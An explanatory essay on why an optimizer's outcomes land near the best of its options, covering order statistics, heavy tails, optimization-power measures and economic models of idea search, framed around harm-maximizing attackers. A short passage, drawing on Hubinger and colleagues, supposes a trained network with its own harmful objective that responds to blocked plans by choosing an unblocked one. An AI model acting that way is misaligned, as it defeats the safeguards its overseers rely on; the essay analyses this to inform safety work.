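# Why an optimizer's outcomes sit near the maximum of what is achievable

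## What does it mean to say that an outcome is a maximum and not a typical draw?

Optimization means searching a set of possibilities for the one that scores best on some measure. A chess program does this when it compares moves, and a burglar does it when he checks the locks along a street. Search matters for risk because it changes which outcomes occur. A random process might produce a certain outcome once in a million tries, while an agent that wants that outcome and compares a million options may get it on its first attempt. *Optimization*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls this effect amplification, meaning that outcomes that were unlikely at the start become likely once something selects for them. The same reasoning applies to human attackers and to harmless searches.

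Suppose an agent has ten options, which would cause 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 20 and 400 deaths. An agent that picks at random causes 43.2 deaths on average, though nine of the ten options cause 20 or fewer. The median is 1.5, and half the time the random agent kills one person or nobody. An agent that wants as many deaths as possible, knows all ten figures and can carry out any option causes 400 deaths every time. It would still cause 400 if the other nine options were each twice as deadly.

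### The terms

A searcher is any agent or process that compares options and acts on the one it ranks highest. "Optimizer" means the same thing here, though some writers use the word more narrowly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper contrasts this with a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but compares nothing, because the person who designed it did the searching.

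An option is a plan the searcher could carry out with the means it has. A plan that needs a laboratory is not an option for a searcher without one. The objective is whatever the searcher ranks options by, whether that is harm or something else. Search effort, written n, is the number of options the searcher compares before choosing. The perfect harm-maximizer above has n = 10. A typical draw is an option picked at random from those available.

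The ceiling is the largest outcome that any available option could produce, here 400. A ceiling may be low, because some domains don't contain the result the searcher wants. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay on how to quantify what a search achieves, pointed out that games range from fair roulette, where intelligence gains you nothing, through blackjack, where it gains you a little, to chess and Go.

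A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The ten options resemble such a distribution, since one option accounts for 400 of the 432 deaths (93%), although ten numbers are too few to establish its shape. A base rate is how often events of a given kind and size have happened in the past. The ten options suggest why base rates can mislead. Five random draws, each from the full list, have a 59% chance of never including the 400, and someone who saw only those draws would then put the worst case at 20 or lower.

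### Six premises

Spelled out, the argument that a searcher's harm will sit near the maximum needs all of the following.

1. The searcher has many options, and they differ widely in how much harm they cause.
2. It can compare them before acting.
3. Its ranking tracks the real results.
4. It keeps looking until it has found the best option, or something close to it.
5. It can carry out the option it picks.
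6. Its objective is harm, or implies harm.

Any of these can fail. If the agent's means limit it to the eight mildest options, the ceiling drops from 400 to 5 and the most brilliant search in the world finds 5. If it looks at only three of the ten, chosen at random, it has a 30% chance of even seeing the 400. An agent content with any option that kills at least three people will take the 3 as readily as the 400, if it happens to come across the 3 first. (Taking the first option that is good enough, and not looking for the best, is called satisficing.)

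Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) helps clarify how comparison, accuracy and execution are related by separating two things that people call optimization. In selection, a process can try many candidates, get feedback on each and output only the best. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a standard algorithm that repeatedly modifies and tests a candidate solution. In control, there is only one real path and every step on it counts, as with a heat-seeking missile. An attacker, or an AI system acting in the world, faces a control problem because it cannot run ten real attacks and keep the best one. It can, however, run a selection process in its head or in a simulation, then act once on the result. Demski notes that this is the best known way to build powerful controllers, and that chess programs work like this.

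The search ranks options by what its model predicts, but the deaths depend on what actually happens, so a searcher can be very good at finding the option its model ranks highest and still do badly. If the searcher knows that a plan may fail in execution, its ranking takes that into account. For example, a plan that would kill 400 if it worked, but works one time in fifty, has an expected toll of 8, so a harm-maximizer would rank it below a reliable plan that kills 20.

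A ranking can be quite inaccurate and still pick out the best option when the options lie far apart. *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* (Ho, Zhao and Jia, 2007) sets out a method for engineers who must choose among a huge number of designs and can run only a crude simulation of each. It starts from the idea that order is easier to get right than value. If you hold a box in each hand, you can usually tell which is heavier, though you would struggle to say by how many grams. In the list of ten, an attacker's estimates would have to be wrong by more than 380 deaths in total to rank the plan that kills 20 above the one that kills 400, whereas an error of just over 2 is enough to swap the plans that kill 3 and 5. The attacker's best option is easy to recognise because it kills so many more people than the rest. This assumes that the errors are not enormous and do not grow with the size of the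 plan. Both assumptions look doubtful for elaborate plans that nobody has tried.

The sixth premise concerns what the searcher wants, whereas the others concern what it can do. An agent that ranks the ten options by profit will take the most profitable one, which might be any of them. Hubinger and colleagues still count unintended optimization as a danger in itself, because a system that optimizes hard for its objective may take extreme actions that its designers did not have in mind. But for harm to follow, the extreme of the objective has to lie near an extreme of harm, which needs a separate argument.

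If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all six would hold together only 26% of the time. Conditional probabilities make sense here because a searcher good enough to compare many options is probably also better than average at judging them. Thorstad notes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which restates Joe Carlsmith's well-known argument that advanced AI might disempower humanity. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on those before it, while Thorstad treats them as unconditional claims. A bigger problem with multiplying is that most of the six premises can be partly true. For example, a ranking that is only roughly right is still better than no ranking. A partial failure weakens the conclusion, so it helps to know which conclusion one wants to draw.

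### Better than typical, high in the ranking, near the ceiling

People who say that a searcher "gets extreme outcomes" may mean any of three things, and they are easy to run together.

The modest claim is that the searcher does better, by its own standard, than a typical draw. This takes very little competence. An agent that can only recognise the three options that kill nobody, and picks at random from the other seven, raises its average death toll from 43.2 to 61.7 and its median from 1.5 to 3.

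A stronger claim is that the outcome ranks high among those that were possible. Yudkowsky's essay makes this precise by counting the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the achieved one by the agent's own preferences, then dividing by the number of all possible outcomes. The result is the probability that an outcome chosen at random would be at least as good. The base-two logarithm of its reciprocal gives the measure in bits, and each extra bit halves this probability.

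The strongest claim is that the outcome's value is close to the maximum, meaning that it causes, say, at least 90% of the harm that the worst available option would cause. The ten options show how much the last two claims can differ.

| Deaths caused | Share of options at least as harmful | Optimization in bits | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 100% |
| 20 | 2 in 10 | 2.3 | 5% |
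| 5 | 3 in 10 | 1.7 | 1.25% |
| 3 | 4 in 10 | 1.3 | 0.75% |

An agent that settles for the second-best option drops only one place in the ranking, or one bit of optimization, but causes 95% less harm. The 20 deaths it causes are more than thirteen times the median of a random draw, yet less than half the random agent's average of 43.2. An outcome can therefore rank high and still fall below the mean of random choice. Anyone who claims that a searcher does "better than typical" on a list like this has to say whether typical means the mean or the median.

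*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) raises the same complaint against Yudkowsky's measure. Coming second out of three should count for more when the second outcome is almost as good as the first than when it is barely better than the third, but a measure that uses only the order cannot distinguish these cases. Using the values themselves would distinguish them, but in standard decision theory an agent's utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a statement such as "a twentieth of the best" has no fixed meaning. The essay tries measuring utilities from the worst possible outcome, but finds that adding an imaginary, terrible outcome that never occurs can then ruin the measure. Death counts avoid this problem because zero deaths is a real zero, but it does affect an attacker's own objective, which might be revenge or publicity.

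Another weakness of rank is that it depends on what one counts as an option. If we add ninety useless plans to the list, the option that kills 20 moves from the top fifth to the top fiftieth, and its score rises from 2.3 bits to 5.6, although nobody has become more dangerous. The random agent's average falls from 43.2 to 4.3. The ceiling is still 400, so a claim about the ceiling, though harder to establish, depends less on how one draws up the list.

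Whether a high rank brings a high value depends on the shape of what Ho and colleagues call the ordered performance curve, which plots the value of every option from best to worst. In their classroom demonstration, 200 designs have true scores that run evenly from 1 to 200. The student adds random noise of up to 100 to each score and checks how many of the true top 12 are still in the top 12. On such an even curve, a design in the top 12 is nearly as good as the best. If the scores were deaths, the option ranked twelfth would kill 189 people, 94.5% of the maximum. By their formula for picking blindly, even 12 designs chosen at random include at least one of the true top 12 about 53% of the time, although the chooser would still have to work out which one it was.

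Engineers are often content with a design that is good enough. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) describes ordinal optimisation as a method for when there is "little hope" of finding the global optimum, and *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (2019) defines success as landing within a chosen top percentile of the true values when the chooser can see only noisy versions of them. This definition suits someone who needs a good design, but it doesn't measure how far the maximum is above the rest of that percentile. With a heavy tail, that distance can account for most of the harm, so a proof that a searcher will land in the top 1% doesn't show that it will come close to the worst case.

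### Aiming at the worst and stumbling on it

There are at least two reasons to think hard about worst cases, and they call for different responses. Something may be aiming for the worst outcome, or bad options may be common enough that a process that isn't aiming for harm is still likely to hit one.

If two options on the list killed 400 each, in place of the 20 and the 400, a random agent would cause 81.2 deaths on average. A defender who made one of the two fail completely would cut that average to 41.2, close to half, so the defence would be worthwhile. The same defence would achieve nothing against the perfect harm-maximizer, which would simply take the other option. The expected harm from a random agent depends on how common the bad options are, but a capable agent searching for harm needs only one that it can find and carry out. The argument that only a small share of an agent's options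 would be disastrous is therefore decent when the agent chooses at random, but close to worthless when a capable agent wants harm.

Both situations can occur within one AI system. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, training a neural network is itself a search through possible settings of the network for those that score well on the training objective. This search doesn't rank networks by harm, so if it produces a harmful one, the likely reason is that many of the well-scoring networks are harmful, and anything that makes harmful ones rarer reduces the risk in proportion. But the trained network may also perform searches, with an objective of its own. If that objective favours harm, blocking nine out of ten harmful plans may only lead the network to choose the tenth. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which training produces such a network were very poorly understood,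 so we can use their distinction to identify which question to ask, but not to estimate how often the bad case occurs.

Some people focus on worst cases without believing that they are common or that anything is aiming for them. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* proposes that part of the field should prioritize finding measures against particularly bad outcomes. The original ten options show why someone might choose this focus. If the agent picks at random, the option that causes 400 deaths comes up only one time in ten, but removing it lowers the average from 43.2 deaths to about 3.6.

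## How far above a typical option is the best of many?

Unlike the agent with ten options, most real searchers have too many options to examine them all, so they take the best of those they do examine. The simplest model treats each examined option as an independent random draw from some distribution of harm. The searcher examines n options, ranks them correctly and carries out the most harmful one, so the harm it causes is the largest of n random draws. Analyzing this maximum is a standard problem in order statistics, the study of samples sorted by size.

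Let F(x) be the probability that one draw causes harm of at most x. The best of n draws causes harm of at most x exactly when every draw does. Because the draws are independent, this happens with probability F(x)^n. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019), in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, point out that this formula is exact for any n.

Suppose one option in a hundred would kill more than 1,000 people. Someone who picks at random has a 1% chance of killing that many. Someone who draws 100 options at random and picks the deadliest has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100), and with 500 options the chance is above 99%.

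### Rank depends only on n

An option's rank can be measured by the share of the distribution that lies below it. For any continuous distribution, a random draw's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because 30% of draws come from the bottom 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. The highest of n such shares is at most u with probability u^n, and its average is n/(n+1). The average follows because n points placed at random on a line of length 1 cut it into n+1 pieces of equal average length, and the last piece is the gap above the highest point. The best of 100 options therefore ranks above 99.01% of the distribution on average, and the best of a million above 99.9999%.

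This derivation does not depend on the shape of the tail. Neither does the chance that one more draw will beat the best so far, which is 1/(n+1) because each of the n+1 draws is equally likely to be the largest. Jones (2022) proves a fuller version in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. For any continuous distribution, n times the share of the distribution above the best draw converges to an exponential distribution with mean 1 as n grows. An exponential variable with mean 1 is below 3 about 95% of the time, so the best of 100 options is in the top 3% about 95% of the time.

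We therefore need very little information about the options to make a claim about rank, which is also what bits of optimization measure. But to say how many people die, we need to know the tail of the distribution of outcomes.

### Four distributions

The table gives the expected maximum, meaning the average value of the best of n draws, for four standard distributions.

| Distribution of options | Average draw | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 | Effect of doubling n |
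|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | Halves the gap below 1 |
| Normal (bell curve), in standard deviations from the mean | 0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 | Adds about 0.2 at n = 1,000, and less later |
| Exponential, in multiples of the mean | 1 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 14.4 | Adds 0.69 |
| Pareto with minimum 1 and a = 2 | 2 | 18 | 56 | 1,770 | Multiplies by 1.41 |

For the uniform distribution, value and rank are the same number, so the expected gap below the ceiling is 1/(n+1).

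The exponential row comes from the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. If n light bulbs have lifetimes that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one year, the first failure comes after 1/n of a year on average. These bulbs don't age, so the remaining n−1 are as good as new, and the next failure takes a further 1/(n−1) of a year on average. The last bulb fails after an average of the whole sum in years, which is close to ln n + 0.58 for large n.

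For the normal distribution, the expected maximum has no known closed form for general n, according to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (2019), so the figures in the table come from numerical calculation. The common rule of thumb √(2 ln n) is too high, giving 3.03 instead of 2.51 for n = 100 and 5.26 instead of 4.86 for n = 1,000,000. The longer formula in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks on networks, is closer, giving 2.56 and 4.88.

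In the Pareto row, the probability that a draw exceeds x is 1/x², and the expected maximum is close to √(πn). With a million draws, the best is below about 1,200 in half of all searches, but a few enormous results pull the average up to about 1,770. For other tail exponents a, the best option grows in proportion to n^(1/a), so a heavier tail (smaller a) gives faster growth. If a is 1 or less, the expected maximum is infinite even for n = 1, and one has to use medians instead.

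Going from 100 options to a million takes 10,000 times as much search and raises the best option's average rank from 99% to 99.9999% in all four rows. The best value rises by 1% in the uniform case, less than doubles in the normal case, and rises a hundredfold in the Pareto case.

Converting the normal row into deaths also requires a mean and a standard deviation. If a type of attack kills 100 people on average with a standard deviation of 10, the deadliest of a million plans kills about 149. A searcher that finds this plan beats 99.9999% of the alternatives and does 49% more harm than someone who picks at random does on average.

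### Three limiting shapes

These four distributions are only examples, but the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem applies more generally. It does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. The theorem concerns the best of n draws, rescaled by subtracting one number that depends on n and dividing by another. If the distribution of the rescaled value converges as n grows, and the limit isn't a single point, then the limit must have one of three shapes. Majumdar and colleagues set out which tails lead to which shape.

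The Weibull shape arises when the options have a ceiling and the share of them above a given value shrinks as a power of that value's distance from the ceiling. More search then brings the best option found closer to the ceiling, as in the uniform row. Tails that fall off faster than any power law, including the normal and the exponential, lead to the Gumbel shape. Power-law tails, such as the Pareto, lead to the Fréchet shape.

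How much luck matters after a long search depends on the distribution of the options. With a million draws from a normal distribution, the best lies between 4.5 and 5.3 standard deviations above the mean nine times out of ten. For the exponential, the range is 12.7 to 16.8 times the mean. For the Pareto with a = 2, it is about 580 to 4,400, and the ratio between the two ends doesn't shrink however long the search continues. Two attackers who search equally hard will therefore do almost equal harm if their options are normally distributed, but if the options have a Pareto tail, one may do seven times as much harm as the other by luck alone.

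A searcher in the Gumbel class can make large or small gains, because the class is very wide. Jones points out that it includes both the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, and the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans. For a standard lognormal, the value that one draw in a million exceeds is about 116 times the median. For the Gompertz, the best of n draws grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, so in practice it stops growing. The theorem also describes the limit as n grows, and Majumdar and colleagues warn that convergence is so slow that the limiting shapes are very hard to see in simulations and experiments. For a searcher who compares a few hundred options, the exact formula F(x)^n is a better guide.

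### A thousand variants of one plan

So far we have assumed that the draws are independent, which favors the optimizer. An attacker who considers a thousand plans has probably considered many small variations on a few.

Suppose that harm follows a bell curve and that all thousand options are variants of a single plan. Each variant's harm is the sum of a part common to all of them and a part of its own. Let the common part account for 90% of the variance, so that any two variants have a correlation of 0.9. Choosing among the variants can improve only the individual part, whose standard deviation is 0.316 of the total (the square root of 0.1). The best variant is therefore expected to be 0.316 × 3.24, or about 1.02, standard deviations better than the mean. That is about the same as the best of four independent plans, which would be 1.03 better on average. A million variants would be equivalent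 to about ten independent plans.

The searcher could do much better with the same thousand comparisons by choosing among ten independent plans with a hundred variants each. The best of these averages at least 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is the average from picking the plan with the best shared part and then its best variant. A thousand independent plans would give 3.24. This suggests that the number of different ideas matters more than the number of options, at least if variants are this similar.

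For normally distributed options, correlation can't raise the expected best by much either. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025), a machine-learning paper, includes a short proof that the expected maximum of n normal variables with the same mean is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above that mean, whether or not they are independent. For a million options, this limit is 5.26 standard deviations, and independent options already reach 4.86.

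If each option resembles only its near neighbours, the n options can be divided into blocks of length ξ, the distance over which the resemblance lasts, as Majumdar and colleagues do. The best option overall is then the best of n/ξ block maxima, which are roughly independent. *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) reviews a more precise version for sequences of values. In many dependent sequences, the best of n values behaves like the best of nθ independent ones, where θ, the extremal index, lies between 0 and 1. This index equals one divided by the average size of the clusters in which extreme values occur. For example, if each value is the largest of three neighbouring random numbers, extremes tend to come in threes and θ is 1/3.

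Clustering lowers the expected best most in heavy-tailed distributions, which are also where searching raises it most. Buriticá and colleagues consider a sequence in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. If the fraction is 0.9 and the noise is normal, θ is 1, so in the long run the dependence makes no difference to the maximum. With heavy-tailed noise of exponent 2, θ is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, because a single huge shock carries over into the values that follow. A thousand such values count as 190 independent ones, which lowers the expected best by about 56%.

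All of this assumes that the options come from one fixed distribution. A searcher that repeatedly modifies its latest plan can end up far from where it began. A crude model of this is the random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. Majumdar and colleagues show that the walk's expected highest point grows with √n. If the steps have a standard deviation of 1, the highest point in a million steps averages about 800, whereas the highest of a million independent draws with the same standard deviation would average 4.9. When a force pulls the walk back towards the middle, the maximum grows with √n at first and later slows to √(ln n). There is no general theory of maxima under strong correlation, so each case needs its own analysis. Treating many variants as a few draws seems right for someone who polishes a single plan, but it could badly underestimate how far someone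 gets by building each plan on the last.

### What each further gain costs

Economists have used the same mathematics to study research. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) sought to explain why the number of US researchers had risen sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model, each research effort draws a production technique from a probability distribution, and firms use the best technique found so far. The working-paper version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), treats an idea as patentable only if it is better than all earlier ideas. After n draws, the next has about a 1/n chance of being patentable, so a steady flow of patents requires ever more researchers.

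Whether productivity keeps growing at a steady percentage rate depends on the tail of the distribution. If the tail is Pareto with exponent a, the productivity of the best technique grows like n^(1/a), where n is the total number of draws. When n rises by 4% a year and a = 2, productivity rises by 2% a year indefinitely. If the tail is exponential, the same 4% adds a fixed absolute amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Under an exponential tail, raising the best option by one more multiple of the mean requires about 2.7 times as many total draws. Going from 14.4 times the mean to 20 therefore takes an increase from a million options to about 270 million. Under a Pareto tail with exponent 2, four times as many draws double the best result at any stage.

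Jones was uncomfortable assuming a Pareto tail, since economists usually derive such distributions from some process. (Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026) describes Zhang Chen's newer model of the search for ideas, which produces a heavy tail in firm sizes this way.) Jones showed that growth can continue with thin tails if the number of options grows extremely fast. Suppose ideas are recipes, and each ingredient can be in or out. Twenty ingredients allow about a million recipes, and forty allow about a trillion. Under an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the best of the million averages 14.4 times the mean and the best of the trillion averages 28.3 times the mean. Doubling the ingredients therefore roughly doubles the best result.

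Jones answers the objection that nobody can evaluate a trillion recipes by saying that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, which one can reject without tasting it. Jones adds that chess grandmasters often find the move that a computer finds by examining billions of positions. This is a fair point about chess, where players get clear feedback from thousands of games. I expect it to apply less well to plans that nobody has carried out, because it's harder to know which combinations to reject.

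The two models also disagree about patents. In both, the yearly flow of record-breaking ideas equals the percentage growth of n, whatever the shape of the tail. Kortum's evidence was that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits steady growth in n and a Pareto tail. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. If the growth of n had sped up that much, a Pareto tail would imply that productivity growth had sped up about eightfold, which it hasn't. Jones takes this as support for thin tails. He accepts that legal reforms may have changed what a patent is, but notes that a separate count of breakthrough patents also rose more than twentyfold over about a century. I find the evidence suggestive at best, since it depends on patents meaning roughly the same thing throughout. Economists still disagree about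 the tail after a century of records on the results of this search, so anyone who claims to know the tail of possible attacks should have a good explanation of how they know it.

### How near the ceiling?

The strongest of the three claims about searchers was that they cause nearly as much harm as the worst available option would. This claim doesn't make sense for the normal, exponential and Pareto distributions, because they have no maximum. Real harm does have a maximum, if only because the number of people is finite, but that isn't enough to make the claim true.

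If deaths per option follow the Pareto distribution with a = 2, cut off at 10,000, the best of 100 options kills about 18 people on average, or 0.2% of the ceiling, and the best of a million kills about 1,590, or 16%. The searcher would have to compare about 430 million options to expect to find one that kills at least 9,000.

Options can also be scarce near the top without any heavy tail. Suppose that a plan does only as much harm as the weakest of ten factors allows, and that each factor is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average plan scores 0.09, the best of 1,000 scores 0.52, and the best of a million scores 0.76. If scores were instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of only 100 plans would score 0.99. Attacks that need many things to go well may look more like the ten-factor case, in which even a search of a million plans leaves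 about a quarter of the possible harm out of reach.

The remaining way to reach the ceiling is to examine every option, as the agent with ten options did. A searcher who examines fewer can fall well short. If the harm on a long list follows a Pareto tail with a = 2, a searcher who examines a random half of the list gets 79% of the ceiling on average. Examining a tenth gets 42%, and examining a hundredth gets 15%. The shortfall is much smaller when tails are thin. In a list of a million options whose values follow a bell curve, the best of a random 10,000 is 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.86 for the best of all.

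The chosen option's harm is close to the maximum when harm has an upper limit and many options fall near it, when the search is large enough to reach the rare worst options, or when the search is exhaustive. If harm follows a bell curve, a partial search can also come fairly close, mostly because the worst option isn't so much worse than the others. When the worst option is far worse than the rest, a search that samples 1% of the list will usually miss it, even though the option it chooses is more harmful than almost everything else on the list.

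## What can be predicted about a searcher whose plans cannot be foreseen?

Calculating how much harm the best of many options would do requires knowing what the options are and how harm varies among them. An outside observer usually knows neither. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) argues that such an observer can still predict the kind of outcome, and illustrates this with a chess match between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. For either player, his guess at the next move would be the best move he could find himself. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov.

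The essay's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive, even without knowing where the journey starts. You do need to believe that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city. If any of these beliefs is wrong, your reason for expecting to arrive is wrong too.

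*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. At every turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You expect the same moves from both programs in any one position, but you expect Deep Blue to do far better over the whole game. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something good that you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So an observer has to know something about an agent's skill to learn anything from a surprising action. A strange plan from a new attacker or an untested AI system could be brilliant or foolish.

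Nobody can predict a pinball's path for more than about twelve bounces, as the research group AI Impacts has calculated. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that everyone still knows the ball will end up in the hole, and this doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another commenter answered that the probability of each bounce is enough to work out where the ball will go, but the probability of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to work out that he will win, because you also have to know that he is trying to win. RandomBlue illustrates this, since it chooses its moves with the right probabilities and still plays badly.

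A third commenter thought there was no puzzle. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. Kasparov is harder to understand than a thermostat, but his record shows that he can beat ordinary masters, so we predict that he will. This seems correct, but it means that much of the support for the prediction comes from his record, and an agent that has never tried anything similar has no such record.

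Anyone could have predicted that a stronger player can give up some material and still win, but even in chess it took many games to find out how much. The chess program Leela plays "odds" games online, in which it starts without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela's bots had played more than a million of these games by December 2025. Playing without a rook, the bots beat grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games. In faster blitz games, a human needs to be close to the strength of an International Master (the title below grandmaster) just to break even when Leela starts without its queen. The announcement adds that probably nobody had imagined such results two years earlier.

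### From search effort to bits

Each bit of optimization halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome that only one in a million would match therefore scores about 20 bits, since twenty halvings give 1 in 1,048,576. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that most real optimization achieves much rarer outcomes. For example, shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

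A searcher who takes the best of n random draws scores roughly log₂ n bits, because on average only 1/(n+1) of the distribution lies above the best draw. Gaining one more bit therefore means about doubling the number of draws. The exact average score is (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) / ln 2, or about log₂ n + 0.83 when n is large. The same sum gave the average life of the last of n light bulbs, and it appears here because, for a single random draw, minus the natural logarithm of the share above it follows an exponential distribution with mean 1.

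The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the standard measure of how much the searcher's results differ from those of someone who picks at random. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities. Let u be the share of the distribution that lies below the outcome. For a random pick, u has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the chance of a share below u is uⁿ, so the density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio is ln n + (n−1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for the best of n. The divergence is therefore ln n − (n−1)/n. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

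| Options compared (n) | Average optimization, in bits | Divergence from random choice, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 | 18.5 |

Someone who picks a single option at random scores 1.4 bits on average, so a low positive score is not a sign of search. The divergence is zero for a single random pick, and it measures how much evidence an observer should expect. If the observer can see how an outcome ranks, the outcome of a million-option search will typically favour the hypothesis of such a search over random choice by about 370,000 to 1.

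But a high score isn't always evidence for a powerful searcher. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noted that if any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence that there isn't one. The chance that the best of a million draws would score 10 bits or less is below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰.

The number of bits is an unreliable guide to how much effort a search took. If an outcome is in the top millionth, the most likely number of random draws behind it is about a million, though anything from 50,000 to 3 million would be unsurprising. But real searchers don't draw at random, and one with good ideas might find the same option at the third attempt. Another commenter on the essay complained that the measure ignores the number of trials. Yudkowsky answered a similar point by saying that he wasn't trying to measure effort, since a problem that is hard for one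 mind may be trivial for another. In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant calls the measure of little practical use, and another replies that it already includes resources such as processor time and memory. That may be true in the sense that a system which wastes its resources will achieve less, but nobody can work out from the score how much a system used.

### Extreme compared with what?

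A high score means that the outcome was unlikely relative to some baseline, and the main objection to the measure is that we choose the baseline. Suppose a thief opens a safe that has 10,000 possible combinations. He has achieved one bit if we count the two outcomes, open and shut, but 13.3 bits if we count combinations.

Continuous outcomes cause the same difficulty. Suppose a fire could spread up to 10 km in every direction and spreads 9 km. If every radius is equally likely, a fire at least this large has a 10% chance, or 3.3 bits. If every burnt area is equally likely, the chance is 19%, or 2.4 bits. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* criticises the related step of numbering the possible states 0, 1, 2 and so on from least to most preferred and then treating these numbers as quantities. It calls this an "unjustified hack", comparable to declaring all possibilities equally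 likely because one has no idea how likely they are.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces counting with a default distribution, which describes what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A score of two bits then means a one-in-four chance of doing at least this well by default. But someone still has to choose the default, and the score depends on that choice. If the default is that nobody touches the safe, it never opens and the thief's score is infinite. If the default is that someone tries one combination at random, the score is 13.3 bits again.

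The choice of reference distribution matters just as much for attacks. Suppose an attack kills 100 people. If an attack this deadly happens in a given city on one day in a million, the attack scores 20 bits against an ordinary day. If one attack in 200 is this deadly, it scores 7.6 bits against other attacks. If a quarter of the plans open to similar groups would kill as many, it scores 2 bits against those plans. All of these could be true of the same attack, so we can't say whether it was extreme without first choosing a reference distribution.

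A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the default is the entire problem. Getting a taco is much easier in Berkeley than in a desert. To set the right default for each place, we would already have to know how hard the task is there, which is close to what we wanted to measure. Another commenter objected that the score seems to depend on the observer's ignorance. A programmer who has written a search algorithm and knows where it will end up isn't surprised by the result, but the algorithm is still optimizing. Alex Altair, who has tried to define optimization, replied that we should ask how surprising the result would be without an optimizer, which the programmer can answer as well as anyone.

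Altair's reply deals with the programmer but not the taco. We still have to decide what the world would be like without the optimizer. For example, if one attacker had stayed home, perhaps nobody would have attacked, or perhaps someone else would have attacked with the same weapons.

Some comparisons hold even when the reference distribution is poorly chosen. Adding ninety useless plans to the original list of ten raises every plan's score by 3.3 bits, so the plan that kills 400 stays exactly one bit ahead of the plan that kills 20. Giving the plans different probabilities could change this gap, but could never put the less deadly plan ahead. If a searcher ranks its options correctly by harm, its top-ranked plan from n random draws is also at least as likely as a single draw to exceed any given death toll, whatever the distribution.

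The prediction that a searcher's plan will rank high applies only to the distribution the searcher draws from. A man with a knife could compare a thousand plans, carry out the best one perfectly, and still kill fewer people than an average bombing. His plan would rank near the top of what he could have done but low among attacks in general. An observer who uses past attacks as the reference distribution therefore can't assume that a searcher who compares many plans will rank high in it.

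The observer can predict the direction and rank of the outcome without knowing the tail of the distribution, but needs the tail to convert that rank into a number of deaths. If deaths follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, the value that one draw in a million exceeds is 100 deaths for a tail exponent of 3, 1,000 for an exponent of 2, and a million for an exponent of 1. An observer who knew for certain that the searcher would achieve 20 bits (about one in a million), but did not know which of these exponents applied, could therefore be wrong about the death toll by a factor of 10,000.

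### The ceiling is out of sight

The worst option may be one that the observer has never thought of, which makes it harder still to predict how close a searcher will come to the worst case. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. In his example, someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house would understand running cold river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. They would leave the air conditioner off their list of options even if they had seen the sketch. An agent can be uncontainable even if it is less competent than the observer overall, because it may search among options that people find hard to think about.

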